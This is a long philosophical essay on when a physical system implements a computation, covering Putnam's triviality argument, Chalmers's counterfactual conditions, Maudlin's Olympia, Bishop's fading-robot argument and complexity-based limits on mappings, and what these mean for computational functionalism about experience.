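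We can see what this excludes by applying Putnam's method to the two halves of a rock. Over four minutes, the left half goes through physical states l1, l2, l3 and l4, and the right half goes through r1, r2, r3 and r4. We label the left half's states 0, 0, 1, 1 and the right half's states 0, 1, 0, 1, then label both halves 0 again in the fifth minute. On the actual run, the rock counts correctly. We can even suppose that each half is a reliable clock, so that l1 always leads to l2.

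But the conditionals also cover combinations that never occurred, such as the left half in l1 with the right half in r2. This combination stands for 0, 1, so the left half should go into a state labelled 1. Instead it goes into l2 as usual, and l2 is labelled 0. Of the sixteen ways to pair a left state with a right state, eight give the wrong result. Other labels wouldn't help, because the counter's next high bit depends on its current low bit, while the left half's next state doesn't depend on the right half.

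This test applies to a combinatorial-state automaton without inputs, so Chalmers can use the test on a person who is blind, deaf and completely paralysed. Even in her case, if one neuron were in a different state, others would respond differently.

### Why the parts must be independent

Without the requirement of separate parts, all the earlier constructions work again. Suppose s1, s2, s3 and s4 are states of the whole rock that follow one another in a reliable cycle. We define "the high bit is 1" as "s3 or s4" and "the low bit is 1" as "s2 or s4". All eight conditionals then hold, because each combination of bits is another name for one of the four states. Chalmers shows that the same method works for every combinatorial-state automaton. If a substate can be any grouping of states of the whole system, then the list of substates doesn't describe real parts.

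Chalmers found false implementations even when the parts occupy separate regions. The rock failed because its left half held no record of the right half's earlier states. Suppose a system has three parts, and at every tick each part copies down the full contents of all three and the input. Each part then contains a full record of the previous state, so we can give it whatever label the automaton's table requires for every combination of states and input. However, the records triple in length at every tick. After 100 ticks they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long, and the system is larger than the known universe. A system imitating a brain in this way would have far more parts and would reach that size within a fraction of a second of the brain's life.

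Chalmers was content that no physically possible system could do this for a complex automaton, but still thought the account needed another condition. He suggested requiring that a uniform causal mechanism underlie each transition, or that each part be causally relevant to what happens next, but did not work out either suggestion. In *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, Mallah thinks the problem is more urgent, because the explosion takes time and a computation can be short.

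He uses a weighing scale to show this. The scale holds up to eight weights, each in its own place and each twice as heavy as the one before. Every combination has a different total, so the pointer's position shows which weights are present. We let each weight stand for one binary digit and label each pointer position "prime" or "not prime" to match the number the weights represent. The scale now "checks" any eight-digit binary number in one step. All the conditionals hold, and every digit has its own region of space. We can also choose, for each weight separately, whether its presence means 1 or 0. With a suitable choice, the empty scale computes that 00010001 (seventeen) is prime.

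Here the person who drew up the labels did all the work of finding the primes. Mallah's remedy is to limit how much information the physical states behind a label may carry. He gives two rules for independence:

1. The physical state behind a part's present value must not reveal the earlier values that determined it, except insofar as the present value reveals them by itself.
2. The physical state behind one part's value must not reveal the present values of the other parts.

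The scale breaks rule 1, because all eight digits can be read from the pointer's position but not from the label "prime". An ordinary AND gate satisfies rule 1. An output of 0 volts shows that at least one input was 0 but not which, and the computational value 0 gives the same information. The gate itself, rather than the labelling, discards the information that the computation discards. Rule 2 excludes the rock with its four whole-system states, because knowing that the rock is in s3 determines both bits. Together, the rules also exclude the clock and dial as an implementation of any automaton with several substates.

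Mallah acknowledges that the rules, taken strictly, exclude too much. A real pointer or wire usually carries faint traces of its history that no mapping uses. He therefore allows us to divide its physical values into non-overlapping ranges, give each range one label, and apply the rules to the ranges. He also considers a grid of bits in which exactly one bit is 1. The column and row of that bit seem to be two independent facts, but both depend on the whole grid, which rule 2 forbids. Mallah makes an exception because swapping rows never changes the column, so each fact depends on a different dimension of the grid.

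Mallah's criterion replaces a loose appeal to separate parts with a test, and it rules out the weighing scale, which Chalmers's condition does not. But it assumes we already have the right list of physical variables. Mallah starts from a fixed description of the system, such as the positions and velocities of particles in classical mechanics. Sprevak mentions a system that stores different substates in the same place as vibrations of different frequencies, as AM radio does with different stations. The substates are independent if we describe the field by the strength of each frequency, but if we describe it by its total strength at each point and moment, they all depend on the same quantities, and rule 2 seems to exclude them unless some further exception applies. Both descriptions contain the same information, so something else must make one of them the right starting point.

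### Sprevak's three challenges

Sprevak uses the radio example to argue that Chalmers's conditions do not block triviality, the most serious of his three challenges for a theory of experience. He first rewrites a combinatorial-state automaton as a finite-state one. Coding each state of the counter as 2 to the power of the high bit times 3 to the power of the low bit gives the sequence 1, 3, 2, 6 and back to 1. The result looks like the same machine in a different notation, and Chalmers has conceded that a finite-state automaton is easy to implement. Only the demand for independent parts separates the combinatorial-state automaton from the finite-state one, so Chalmers's defence depends on what "independent" means.

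Sprevak argues that separate regions of space are neither necessary nor sufficient for independence. They aren't necessary, given cases like the radio and early computers that stored data as pulses travelling through the same tube of mercury and told the pulses apart by their timing. Chalmers mentions virtual memory, in which a computer moves a piece of data from place to place as space becomes free. He suggests saying that such a computer implements a more complicated automaton with fixed parts, and that this automaton is related to the original one purely mathematically.

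To show that separate regions aren't sufficient, Sprevak takes several neighbouring regions of an ordinary object and treats each as an open system. By Putnam's theorem, each region implements any finite automaton. He counts events at the borders as the regions' inputs and outputs, so that together the regions go through the states of any combinatorial-state automaton. He says it is "not hard" to give these transitions counterfactual force.

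That last step is harder than he suggests. As the two halves of the rock showed, one region must respond differently when its neighbour is in a different state, and no labelling of the border can create that difference. In classical physics with perfectly precise states, each region might carry a tiny trace of everything its neighbours did. But a mapping that relied on such traces would break down whenever a stray photon arrived, so it would fail the reliability condition. Sprevak's argument therefore shows that "independent" needs a better definition than "in different places". It does not show that ordinary objects satisfy all of Chalmers's conditions at once.

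Sprevak's challenge about generality concerns Chalmers's claim that we can redescribe any computer as a combinatorial-state automaton and then apply the definition. Sprevak accepts that the redescribed machine would give the same outputs, but doubts that it would compute them in the same way. A Turing machine has a head that follows rules and a tape that holds data, and the head must pass every square in between to get from square 1 to square 15,000. In a combinatorial-state automaton, the head and the tape are entries in one long list, and any entry can depend directly on any other. We could mark which entries are the head and which are the tape, but other kinds of computer would need different and incompatible markings. The models that cognitive scientists use differ even more from combinatorial-state automata. MOSAIC, a model of how the brain controls movement, uses continuously changing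 quantities and has no common clock.

Miłkowski (2011) largely agrees with Chalmers's structural analysis but objects to specifying every computation as a combinatorial-state automaton. Egan (2012) argues that computational models of cognition typically don't satisfy Chalmers's notion of implementation. She also thinks that deviant mappings don't undermine these models once we consider what the organism uses a computation for.

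For a functionalist about experience, this matters only if the lost distinctions affect experience. They might, because computational functionalists usually hold that the algorithm matters as well as the outputs, and Sprevak objects that the translation distorts algorithms. Chalmers considers it plausible but not obvious that an automaton with discrete states can capture the causal organisation on which minds depend, which may be continuous or even non-computable.

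Sprevak also asks what kind of relation a mapping is. If it depends on minds, so does implementation, and we can't explain minds by the computations that brains implement. If it relates physical states to mathematical objects, those objects must exist, which many philosophers deny. This challenge is weaker, because measuring temperature also pairs physical states with numbers, and few people conclude that a kettle's temperature depends on anyone's mind. Sprevak acknowledges that other fields share the difficulty but doesn't think this solves it.

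He still thinks requiring independent parts is the most promising idea, and would explain their independence by what they represent. This would help a theory of experience only if we could say what a part represents without mentioning anyone who interprets it.

### Many automata in one system

Chalmers concludes that whether a system implements a given automaton is an objective matter, and that Searle's wall almost certainly does not run WordStar. His conclusion is well supported for ordinary rocks and walls, because nothing in them has the pattern of dependence that a complex automaton requires. A clock still implements some very simple automata. On Mallah's criterion, it even counts as a one-bit oscillator if we label its successive states 0, 1, 0, 1. Mallah considers this harmless, because a larger computation can't use that bit as an input unless something in the system actually oscillates.

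But Chalmers accepts that a system can meet these conditions for more than one automaton. He says that every system implements the trivial one-state automaton, and that a brain probably implements many automata, depending on which part of it we consider and in how much detail. He also accepts that two automata in the same system might each be sufficient for a mind. If a powerful computer ran two suitable AI programs at once, he would expect two minds. He applies the same reasoning to Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows a program for answering questions in Chinese. The person's brain implements one automaton and the marks on paper implement another, so there may be two minds in the room. He therefore proposes that we attribute a mind to a system together with an automaton, rather than to the system alone.

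Automata that share the same parts are harder to tell apart than two programs on one computer. The right-hand lever in the box is a one-bit oscillator by itself, and both levers together are a counter. If we now let "up" stand for 0 and "down" for 1, the same box counts down from 3 to 0. All eight conditionals for a downward counter are true of it, each lever still has its own place, and neither Chalmers's conditions nor Mallah's rules favour one direction over the other.

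## Whether what did not happen can matter to experience

The counterfactual condition keeps Searle's wall from running WordStar, because the wall would not have responded to a different keystroke as the program requires. It also has an odd consequence. Whether someone has a toothache now depends partly on how her brain would have responded to a noise that nobody made. Critics of computational functionalism turn this into an argument:

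1. A system has a toothache whenever it performs a certain computation.
2. A system performs that computation only if it would also have followed the rules from other states and with other inputs.
3. Two systems can go through exactly the same physical activity for five minutes even though only one of them meets this condition.
4. What a system experiences during those five minutes depends only on the physical activity that occurs in it during that time.
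5. So if the system that meets the condition has a toothache, the other one has a toothache too.

This doesn't strictly contradict computational functionalism, which says that the right computation is sufficient for a toothache, not that it is necessary. But the second system can be very simple. If it has a toothache while computing nothing of interest, the first system's computation no longer seems to explain its toothache.

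### A robot with fewer and fewer branches

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, starts from a machine that Turing described, a wheel with three positions that moves on by one position every second unless somebody applies a brake. If we don't know what the brake will do, each position has two possible successors, and after ten seconds there are 1,024 possible histories. As *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) points out, the number of histories soon exceeds the number of atoms in the known universe, so a simple counter can't easily imitate a machine with inputs. But if we know that the brake stays off, the only possible history is 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 and so on. A car's milometer can imitate that if we map its readings to the wheel's positions by Putnam's method.

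Bishop applies this to a robot, R1, whose program meets Chalmers's conditions and, we suppose, gives it experiences. R1 looks at a red square that never changes and keeps reporting its colour. A second robot, R2, goes through the same sequence of computational states, but gets them from a counter or a rock by Putnam's mapping. On Chalmers's view, only R1 sees red.

Bishop then deletes, at a point where R1's program could branch, a sequence of transitions that R1 never enters while it looks at the square. He repeats this until R1's program is a single line of states, like R2's. If R1 saw a vivid red at the start and R2 sees nothing, the experience must have faded or stopped somewhere in between. Yet each robot in the series differs from the one before only in lacking some transitions that neither makes. Bishop finds it implausible that this difference could affect what the robot sees, so he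 concludes that R1 and R2 have the same experience. Since any open physical system can supply R2's states, experience would then be everywhere.

Bishop calls the argument "Dancing with Pixies" and means it as a *reductio*, which refutes a claim by drawing an absurd conclusion from it. *From Maps to Metabolism* lists rocks, clouds, rivers and the economy among the things that would be conscious. Bishop has also used the argument against a project by researchers at the universities of Essex and Bristol, who hoped to make a robot called Cronos conscious.

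Chalmers objects that R1 responds to its input while R2 only runs like clockwork. Bishop answers by imagining that R1's frame store, which holds the image from its camera, is damaged so that it always contains a red square, whatever is in front of the robot. R1 no longer responds to the world, but its program is unchanged and reads the same numbers as before, so its experience should be unchanged too, as in a hallucination of red.

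That seems right, but Bishop needs more. The parts of R1's program still respond to one another. If the part that recognises colours were in a different state, the part that produces speech would say a different word. Chalmers relies on these internal conditionals for a person who is blind, deaf and completely paralysed, and a broken camera does not remove them. They disappear only when Bishop cuts the program down to a list, and for that step he has to assume that unused transitions can't matter.

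On his website, Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik gives a version with ordinary software. Suppose a Python program R is conscious when we run it on an input X. Since we know X, we can write its values into the program beforehand, which gives us R′. Some branches of R′ will now never run, and deleting them gives us R″. In miniature, the three programs might look like this:

- R: read the colour from the camera; if it is red, do A; otherwise, do B.
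- R′: set the colour to red; if it is red, do A; otherwise, do B.
- R″: do A.

Tomasik says that, on Chalmers's view, R is conscious on X and R″ is less so, although R″ performs roughly the same operations. He shares Bishop's doubts about making the counterfactual condition mandatory, but he also shows why we might want one. In his example, a program has two branches. If London is windy, Santa Claus flies to New York, and if it is calm, the Earth goes round the sun. On a calm day, the world does what the program prescribes, but it would not have done so if the day had been windy.

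Tomasik's "roughly" leaves the functionalist a reply. R reads a camera and compares two colours, and R″ does neither, so the programs differ in what they actually do. A functionalist could say that the comparison matters and the unused instruction B doesn't. Keeping the comparison and deleting only B would repair the example, but in a real computer it is hard to be sure that nothing else changes.

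Tomasik himself isn't troubled by the dilemma, because he doesn't think there is a deep fact about whether R″ is conscious. He regards consciousness as something we attribute to physical systems, and says he would face "some big headaches" otherwise. His position is consistent, but a functionalist who adopts it can no longer say that a computation is sufficient for a toothache in the sense that matters to the person who has one.

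### A machine with almost nothing to do

In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) designs a machine for which the activity really is the same. He asks how little a machine could physically do while running a program that is supposed to suffice for an experience. He doesn't allow Putnam's kind of trick, such as calling a rock's first minute on a table one state and its second minute another. He also doesn't rely on it seeming absurd that water pipes could have toothaches, since he finds it just as hard to understand how neurons could.

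We start with Klara, a Turing machine running a program that, by assumption, produces a toothache. Her tape is a row of water troughs, each either full (1) or empty (0). Maudlin then builds a second machine, Olympia:

1. He rearranges the troughs so that they stand in the order in which Klara visits them on one particular run. If she visits a trough twice, he puts a second trough at the later place and joins the two with a pipe.
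2. He replaces Klara with an arm that moves from left to right, filling or emptying each trough as she would have done on that run.
3. He fits each trough with a float, held by a latch until the arm arrives.
4. He chains each float to a wooden block that jams the gears of a copy of Klara. The copy is frozen in the state that Klara would have been in at that step.

After the first two steps, the machine only replays a run. The arm does the same thing whatever is in the troughs, so it can't be performing any computation that a functionalist would connect with a mind. The last two steps make the machine respond to what is in the troughs. If a trough contains the wrong amount of water, its float moves and pulls out the block, the copy of Klara takes over, and the arm stops. For a run that ends at step N, Maudlin needs N + 2 copies, including one that carries on when the arm has finished.

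Olympia now does what the program requires for every possible tape. Maudlin counts the machine as being in a given computational state if a running copy of Klara is in that state, or if the arm is at a step where Klara would have been in it. But on the original tape, no float moves, no gear turns, and all the copies of Klara stay idle.

Maudlin then disables the copies without touching them. He either hangs a thin piece of metal between the gear teeth of each copy, where it would jam the gears if they started to turn, or lets the chains rust until they would snap if a float pulled on them.

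| Machine | What it does on the original tape | Would it handle a different tape? |
|---|---|---|
| The arm alone | the arm fills and empties troughs | no |
| Olympia | the same, and latches open | yes |
| Olympia with the extra metal | the same as Olympia | no |
| Olympia with rusted chains | the same as Olympia | no |

According to the functionalist, Olympia has a toothache until the extra metal is in place, though the metal touches nothing. In the version with rusting chains, she has a toothache on every run until the chains become too weak, and none after that, though nothing else about her runs has changed.

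Olympia may not perform the computation at all. The position of her arm shows how far the run has gone, and therefore which state she was in one step earlier, even when her present computational state doesn't. Mallah's first rule of independence seems to forbid a mapping from physical to computational states that allows this, although he doesn't use the rule against Maudlin.

Excluding Olympia wouldn't settle the matter, because Maudlin raises the same question about brains. Suppose scientists record every neuron in someone's brain twice, and the recordings match exactly. Between the recordings, somebody cut a connection between neurons that stayed silent both times. The brain would now respond differently in some circumstances, so on the functionalist's view, the person's experience may have changed. Maudlin says the functionalist must even allow that she was conscious during the first recording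 but not the second. That claim is too strong for a single connection, since a functionalist can say a small change in the computation makes little or no difference. The claim is more plausible if someone cuts every connection the brain didn't use.

### Activity and structure

These arguments depend on premise 4, that experience depends only on the activity that occurs. Maudlin defends it by pointing out that experiences happen at particular times. Someone can have a toothache at 12:05, and stimulating an area of the brain can produce a pain at the moment of stimulation. A pain is also complete while someone feels it, so it is hard to see how an object that has no effect on the system could change the pain.

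But the brains in such experiments had their usual connections, so the results would have been the same if experience depended on both activity and the surrounding structure. An experiment that changed the structure while keeping the activity exactly the same wouldn't help either, because the person would say and do the same things during that time, including giving the same answers to questions about how she feels. The premise therefore has to rest on its plausibility.

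A functionalist can reject it and still hold that experience depends on the physical world. A glass that is never dropped is still fragile because of how its molecules are arranged. Likewise, what R1 would do if it saw a blue square depends on its present structure, and deleting a branch changes that structure. Bishop's argument has been taken to show that a functionalist must accept that two systems can differ in experience when they differ only in something non-physical. *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness* rejects this conclusion, and seems right to, because instructions in a memory and metal between gears are physical.

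Maudlin answers that two systems can differ in structure without differing in what happens. If we remove pins that the ball never comes near from a pinball table, the ball takes the same path for the same reasons, although it would have taken a different path if we had launched it differently. Mallah replies that even idle parts obey the laws of motion. When the forces on a gear cancel out, the gear stays still *because* they cancel, and it would have moved if they hadn't. He also appeals to a rival intuition that if-then relationships and feedback loops are just the sort of thing that would matter for consciousness.

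Mallah's point about forces shows that idle parts are physically real, which Maudlin never denied. It doesn't explain why a toothache should depend on them. A functionalist might add that we can't describe what happens without conditionals, since saying that the arm emptied a trough arguably implies that the trough would otherwise have stayed full. But that conditional is true with or without the extra metal. The metal changes only what the idle copies would have done, so the functionalist still has to explain why experience would depend on that.

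On a mailing list, Brent Meeker objected that Maudlin's argument assumes a classical world, whereas in a quantum world the alternatives always occur with some probability. This may mean that no part of a real machine is perfectly idle. However, functionalists normally ignore tiny physical differences that don't affect the computation, so they can't easily rely on them here.

Rejecting premise 4 also makes a person's experience depend on her surroundings. *On Shiller's "Bomb Threats for Functionalists"* discusses a bystander near a bomb that would have gone off if he had acted in any other way. By luck, it never goes off. The bomb replaces almost all the dispositions his brain would otherwise have had with a disposition to be vaporised, but he still seems to be conscious.

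Mallah responds to cases like this by imagining a computer with a monitor that would force it back onto a fixed sequence if it departed from that sequence. The computer never departs from the sequence, so the monitor never acts. Mallah proposes leaving the monitor out of the mapping and treating its inaction as a fixed input to the rest of the system, which is a normal computer. The resulting computation is not quite the original one, but it may be closely enough related to produce the same experience.

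The same treatment would work for the bomb, because ignoring it leaves a normal brain, but not for Olympia, because ignoring her idle copies of Klara leaves only the arm. Mallah also warns against treating trivial computations as closely related to complex ones. If a row of switches already shows the right answer to a calculation, the switches don't become a calculator just because Bob would have reset them had the question been different. These verdicts are sensible, but a functionalist who relies on them needs a definition of "closely related" that doesn't depend on which cases we already believe to be conscious.

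Maudlin thinks functionalists face a further problem. They often ask how it could matter whether a signal travels through a neuron or through silicon. If they allow a piece of metal that touches nothing to make a difference, they can't dismiss a change of material so easily. They can reply that a good silicon neuron preserves the conditionals and the metal doesn't. But this reply assumes that the conditionals are what matters, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts computational functionalism.

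### Losing experience without noticing

Bishop's argument is a variation on a more detailed functionalist argument for silicon minds, in which surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that behave in the same way. She goes on talking and acting as before, and she can't notice a change at any stage. It seems to follow that her experience hasn't changed, and that a brain made of chips would be as conscious as hers. R1 likewise keeps reporting a red square throughout Bishop's deletions, which might suggest that it goes on seeing one.

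Mallah's *partial-brain argument* challenges the inference that a person who notices no change in her experience has undergone none. This time, the surgeons remove neurons without replacing them. By extraordinary luck, the remaining neurons still receive exactly the signals that the missing ones would have sent. The rest of the brain therefore behaves as it would have in a whole brain, and can't register that anything is missing. But near the end, too few cells remain to support the experience she had at the start. The parts responsible for colour vision, for instance, are gone. So her experience must have shrunk without her noticing.

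If that is possible, a functionalist can accept that R1's experience gradually fades as Bishop deletes branches, even though R1 still says "red". Mallah accepts that the argument for silicon minds then fails for the same reason. He doesn't think this refutes computational functionalism, but it loses one of its main supporting arguments. It also follows that people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Mallah considers this plausible because people rarely notice how little detail they see at the edges of their vision.

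His argument answers only part of Bishop's objection. Surgeons who remove neurons stop some of the brain's activity, so it isn't surprising that some of the experience goes too, but Bishop stops no activity by deleting an unused branch. The partial brain shows that fading could go unnoticed, but we still have no explanation of why deleting the branch would cause any fading.

### Letting replays count

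The remaining option is to give up premise 2 and accept that a replay has the same experience as the original run. *Conscious Computations* argues that Maudlin confuses an algorithm for computing a function with the actual computations. If a computation is only the actual passage from input to output, then Olympia performs the same computation with or without the extra machinery, and what the idle copies would have done is irrelevant. In the exchange with Meeker, Stathis Papaioannou likewise said that one can accept Maudlin's reasoning and hold that experience depends on a recording.

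Dropping the counterfactual condition is an easy answer to Maudlin, but the condition was there to exclude the rock. Without it, a functionalist who allows Putnam's mappings has to say that the rock has a toothache too. She also has to accept something like the conclusion of a story by Arnold Zuboff, which Maudlin discusses. In the story, scientists cut the connections between a brain's neurons and attach a cartridge to each neuron that makes it fire when it would have fired if still connected. They then scatter the neurons across the universe. If the pattern of firing is enough for experience, the experience continues. A functionalist who keeps the counterfactual condition can deny this, because each neuron would now fire whatever the others did.

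Others suggest that computations exist as abstract objects, as numbers are sometimes said to, and produce experience without any physical system. Mallah objects that sequences without the right conditionals would exist in the same way, so we would still have to say whether those produce experience.

Maudlin allows that the right conditionals may be necessary for experience, but suggests that the system's physical activity must also support them directly. A brain made of silicon or water pipes could meet this requirement, because its parts affect one another as neurons do. Zuboff's scattered neurons fail it because they don't affect one another, and Olympia fails it because its conditionals depend on machinery that does nothing.

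Maudlin concludes from this that we should abandon computational functionalism, since he thinks Olympia runs the right program but has no toothache. A functionalist could instead add the requirement to her rule for when a system implements a program, and deny that Olympia runs this one. The functionalist would then have to define "directly". Any brain has connections that carry no signal during a given toothache, and the definition would have to settle which of them, if any, belong to the computation.

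## What a contrived mapping costs

Putnam's mappings look absurdly complicated, and many people think that is what's wrong with them. For a functionalist, this complaint has an advantage over the counterfactual condition. It concerns the mapping itself, so she needn't explain how idle gears or unused branches could affect a toothache. But someone who calls a mapping "prohibitively complex" could mean any of four things:

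- It is large as a table. We would need a great many bits to write every physical state next to the computational state it stands for.
- It has a long description. Even the shortest program that specifies the mapping is long. The length of that program in bits is the mapping's description length, or Kolmogorov complexity.
- It is slow to apply. Given a physical state, a computer needs many steps to work out the computational state.
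- It is hard to find. Someone who has the physical system but not the mapping would have to search for a long time.

The same object can have descriptions of very different lengths. A table of the first billion digits of π is long, for example, but a few lines of code can generate those digits.

### A machine that runs for a million steps

Suppose a machine has 1,000 bits of state and runs for 1,000,000 steps without any input. We want to map a rock's states onto the machine's, and we assume the rock contains a clock, such as a decaying isotope.

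We could write the mapping as a table with a 1,000-bit state for each of the million moments, which would take about 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes. Looking up a state would be quick, because finding one row among a million in time order takes about 20 comparisons.

Or we could write a rule that reads the time *t* from the rock, then runs the program for *t* steps from its start state. The rule has to contain the program, say 10,000 bits, and the start state, another 1,000, so it takes about 11,000 bits, plus a little for reading the clock. It specifies the same mapping as the table in about a ninety-thousandth of the space. But to learn which state the rock is in at the end, we now have to run the program for a million steps.

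We can compromise between the two. For example, if we store every thousandth state, we need about a million bits and never have to run the program for more than about a thousand steps.

For a real computer running the same program, the mapping lists the location of the memory cell for each of the 1,000 bits and the voltage that separates 0 from 1 in that cell. At 30 bits for each entry, the list takes 30,000 bits. If the cells form a regular grid, a few hundred bits may be enough to give the position of one corner, the spacing and the threshold.

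| | Rock, with the table | Rock, with the rule | Computer, with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | about 10⁹ bits | about 11,000 bits | at most about 30,000 bits |
| Work to read the last state | about 20 comparisons | a million steps of the program | 1,000 comparisons |
| Length if the run is twice as long | doubles | almost the same | the same |
| If we change the program | we need a new table | we need a new rule | the same list works |

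The computer's mapping, like the rock's, would take about 10⁹ bits if we wrote it as a table with a row for each state, so table size is a poor objection to the rock's mapping. Description length doesn't settle the matter either, since the rock's rule is shorter than the computer's list unless the computer's memory cells are arranged tidily. In general, the rock has a short mapping if the program is much shorter than its run.

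The last row of the table is more informative. The computer's list works for any program because it doesn't mention the program, whereas the rock's rule contains the program. Requiring engineers to fix the mapping beforehand would exclude only labels that somebody makes up afterwards. It wouldn't exclude the rock's rule, because we can write "read the time, then run the program" before the rock's run starts. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, point out that people who build a computer know how to decode its states before it starts, whereas nobody knows this for a cell or a brain.

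Inputs make a table much longer. With 8 input bits at each step, there are 2⁸⁰ possible input histories after ten steps, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, and the counterfactual condition requires a mapping to cover all of them. At a billion rows per second, writing the table for those ten steps would take about 38 million years. But the rule hardly grows if the rock keeps a record of its inputs, as Chalmers's input memory does. The rule then becomes "read the record, then run the program on it". Without a record, the mapping must supply the inputs itself, which takes 8 million bits for a single history of a million steps.

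So a mapping can meet counterfactual requirements even when all the computation is in the mapping rather than the system. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) makes a similar point about models of computation in general, presenting a result by Sutter and colleagues as an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's. If we may use any translation between a system and a model, the translation itself guarantees that we can control the system to match every counterfactual in the model. We therefore have to limit the translation, whether by requiring independent parts, as Mallah's rules do, or by restricting how complex it can be.

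### A waterfall that plays chess

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects to the amount of computation needed to apply the mapping. His example is a waterfall. If the laws of physics are reversible, different initial states of the water lead to different final states. If we can label these states as freely as Putnam labels a rock's, we can let the initial states stand for chess positions and the final states for good replies, so that the waterfall "plays chess".

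Aaronson asks how we would use a waterfall to choose a chess move. We would need an efficient algorithm to turn the position into an initial state of the waterfall, and the final state into a good move. He thinks it overwhelmingly likely that any such algorithm would solve the chess problem by itself. He therefore conjectures that for any chess-playing algorithm that consults the waterfall, there is another that plays equally well, takes similar time and memory, and doesn't consult it. If he is right, the waterfall doesn't help us play chess, however we interpret its states.

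This is a conjecture, and its truth depends on the physics of waterfalls and on how we write their states as strings of 0s and 1s. We could cheat by choosing a way of writing them that already includes the best move. Aaronson replies that computer scientists always assume a reasonable way of writing the problem down. Factoring would be trivial if we wrote every whole number as a list of its prime factors, but nobody would count that as solving the problem. The reply is good but incomplete, because someone still has to say what is reasonable. That choice is much less free than Putnam's choice of labels, though, because two ways of writing the states lead to the same verdict if a computer can quickly convert between them.

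More worryingly, the test seems to reject machines that really do compute. An algorithm that consults a light switch could flip a bit itself with no more computation. By this test, the switch contributes nothing, even though it implements a two-state table if any physical system does.

Aaronson discusses a similar difficulty in complexity theory. Computer scientists call a problem P-complete if it is among the hardest that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The test is whether every other problem of this kind can be translated into it. But if the translator may itself use polynomial time, it can solve the other problem directly, and every problem would pass the test. Computer scientists therefore allow only a weaker translator, for instance one whose working memory has about log *n* bits for an input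 of *n* bits. Aaronson concludes that calling a waterfall's computation equivalent to a chess program's means something only if the translator is too weak to do either computation.

This version handles the light switch better. A translator that can only replace "contacts touching" with "on" can't flip a bit by itself, so it needs the switch to do that. The same translator gets nothing useful from the rock.

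Cotler and Rezchikov (2024), in *Computational Dynamical Systems*, build such a limit into a definition of what it takes for a continuous physical system to run a Turing machine. An encoder E turns each configuration *s* of the Turing machine into a point, the system's law of change *f* moves the points, and a decoder D turns points back into configurations. Decoding an encoded configuration must give it back, so D(E(*s*)) = *s*. If T is one step of the Turing machine, they also require that:

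For every point *x* that decodes to *s*, applying *f* to *x* some number of times gives a point that decodes to T(*s*).

The encoder E and decoder D must both be fast, for example running in time proportional to the length of the configuration. Cotler and Rezchikov warn that otherwise E and D could do the entire computation, and the definition would exclude almost nothing.

With the limit in place, they can prove which systems can run every program. They construct a smooth map of a disc that can do this despite small disturbances to the encoded states. They also prove that no area-preserving map on a region of finite area can do this. The proof uses a machine that counts upwards forever. Every number needs its own patch of the region, and the map must carry each patch into the next. Since the map preserves area, no patch can be smaller than the one before, and a region of finite area doesn't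 have room for infinitely many such patches.

These theorems show that a limit on computational resources can turn "what does this system compute?" into a question with provable answers. But they apply to machines with unlimited memory, and a brain's memory is finite. Complexity theory has trouble with finite problems generally. Aaronson acknowledges that perfect play on an ordinary chessboard would take perhaps 10⁶⁰ steps, which counts as a constant, so theorists must consider boards of every size. He replies that results about growth usually remain informative for practical sizes. That is reasonable for chess, but nobody has said which series of ever larger brains we should consider when asking about one person's toothache.

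### Does the rock save us any bits?

We can ask a similar question about description length. Let K(*x*) be the description length of *x*, and K(*x* | *y*) the length of the shortest program that produces *x* when it can read *y*. One proposal is to compare a computation's run with the history of a physical system by calculating

> K(run | history) / K(run).

A ratio near 0 means the history contains nearly everything we need to reconstruct the run, and a ratio near 1 means it is no help. In the million-step example, K(run) is about 11,000 bits. A complete record of the rock doesn't reduce the number of bits needed, so the ratio is about 1. A record of the computer's voltages reduces that number to a few hundred if the memory cells form a grid, so the ratio is about 0.03.

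This is better than measuring the mapping, because it measures what the physical system contributes. But it can fail for a real computer whose memory cells are scattered. If the list of their locations takes 30,000 bits, the shortest way to produce the run is to ignore the voltages and run the 11,000-bit program, so the ratio for that computer is 1 as well. The answer can also depend on how we encode the rock or the sand in a sandstorm as a string of 0s and 1s, and the natural encoding may just be the one that people find easiest to read.

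*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) uses conditional description length to keep Putnam's argument from giving every system infinite intelligence. It counts only independent outputs. If what a wall does at one time determines what it does later, then K(later | earlier) is much smaller than K(later), so the wall's outputs aren't independent and it scores about zero. But this test can't distinguish a computer running a program from a rock that is merely mapped onto the same run, because each state of a deterministic computer also follows from the one before. The proposal therefore has to rely on how a system responds to different inputs. That may be appropriate for measuring intelligence, but it doesn't help with the case of a completely paralysed patient in pain.

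### Computing with a list of integers

A more provocative version of the complaint replaces the rock with a list of consecutive integers. We map the first step of a computation to 1, the second to 2, and so on. By Putnam's reasoning, the integers run the program, but they don't do anything. Any computing that took place was done by whoever worked out what each integer stands for. The same would be true of the rock, much as Copeland objected that the ordinary computer had done all the wall's computing.

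People who argue this way sometimes add that mapping arbitrary Turing machines to the integers would require solving the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will ever stop. No program can do this in every case. They reason that somebody has to finish the mapping beforehand, which would take forever for a machine that never stops, so we would first have to check which machines stop.

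This part of the argument fails because we can map the first million steps of a program by running it for a million steps, whether or not it would ever stop. The rule "run the program for *t* steps" covers even an endless run, and it takes 11,000 bits to write down. Besides, a critic of functionalism doesn't need to map every Turing machine to a rock, just one program that suffices for a toothache. A machine with 1,000 bits of state and no inputs also either stops or begins to repeat itself within 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, so the halting problem is solvable for such machines.

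The claim that the mapping, not the physical system, does the computing is more serious, but there is a good reply to it. The simple mapping account requires only that a mapping exist, and a mathematical function exists whether or not anyone computes it. Nobody has ever computed the mapping for a human brain, yet people have toothaches, so the lack of a computed mapping can't be what stops a bag of popcorn from having a toothache. The popcorn's mapping also differs from the rulebook in Searle's Chinese room, to which some people compare it. The rulebook does seem to be part of the system, but the man in the room follows it to decide what to do, whereas the popcorn would move in the same way if nobody had ever thought of the mapping.

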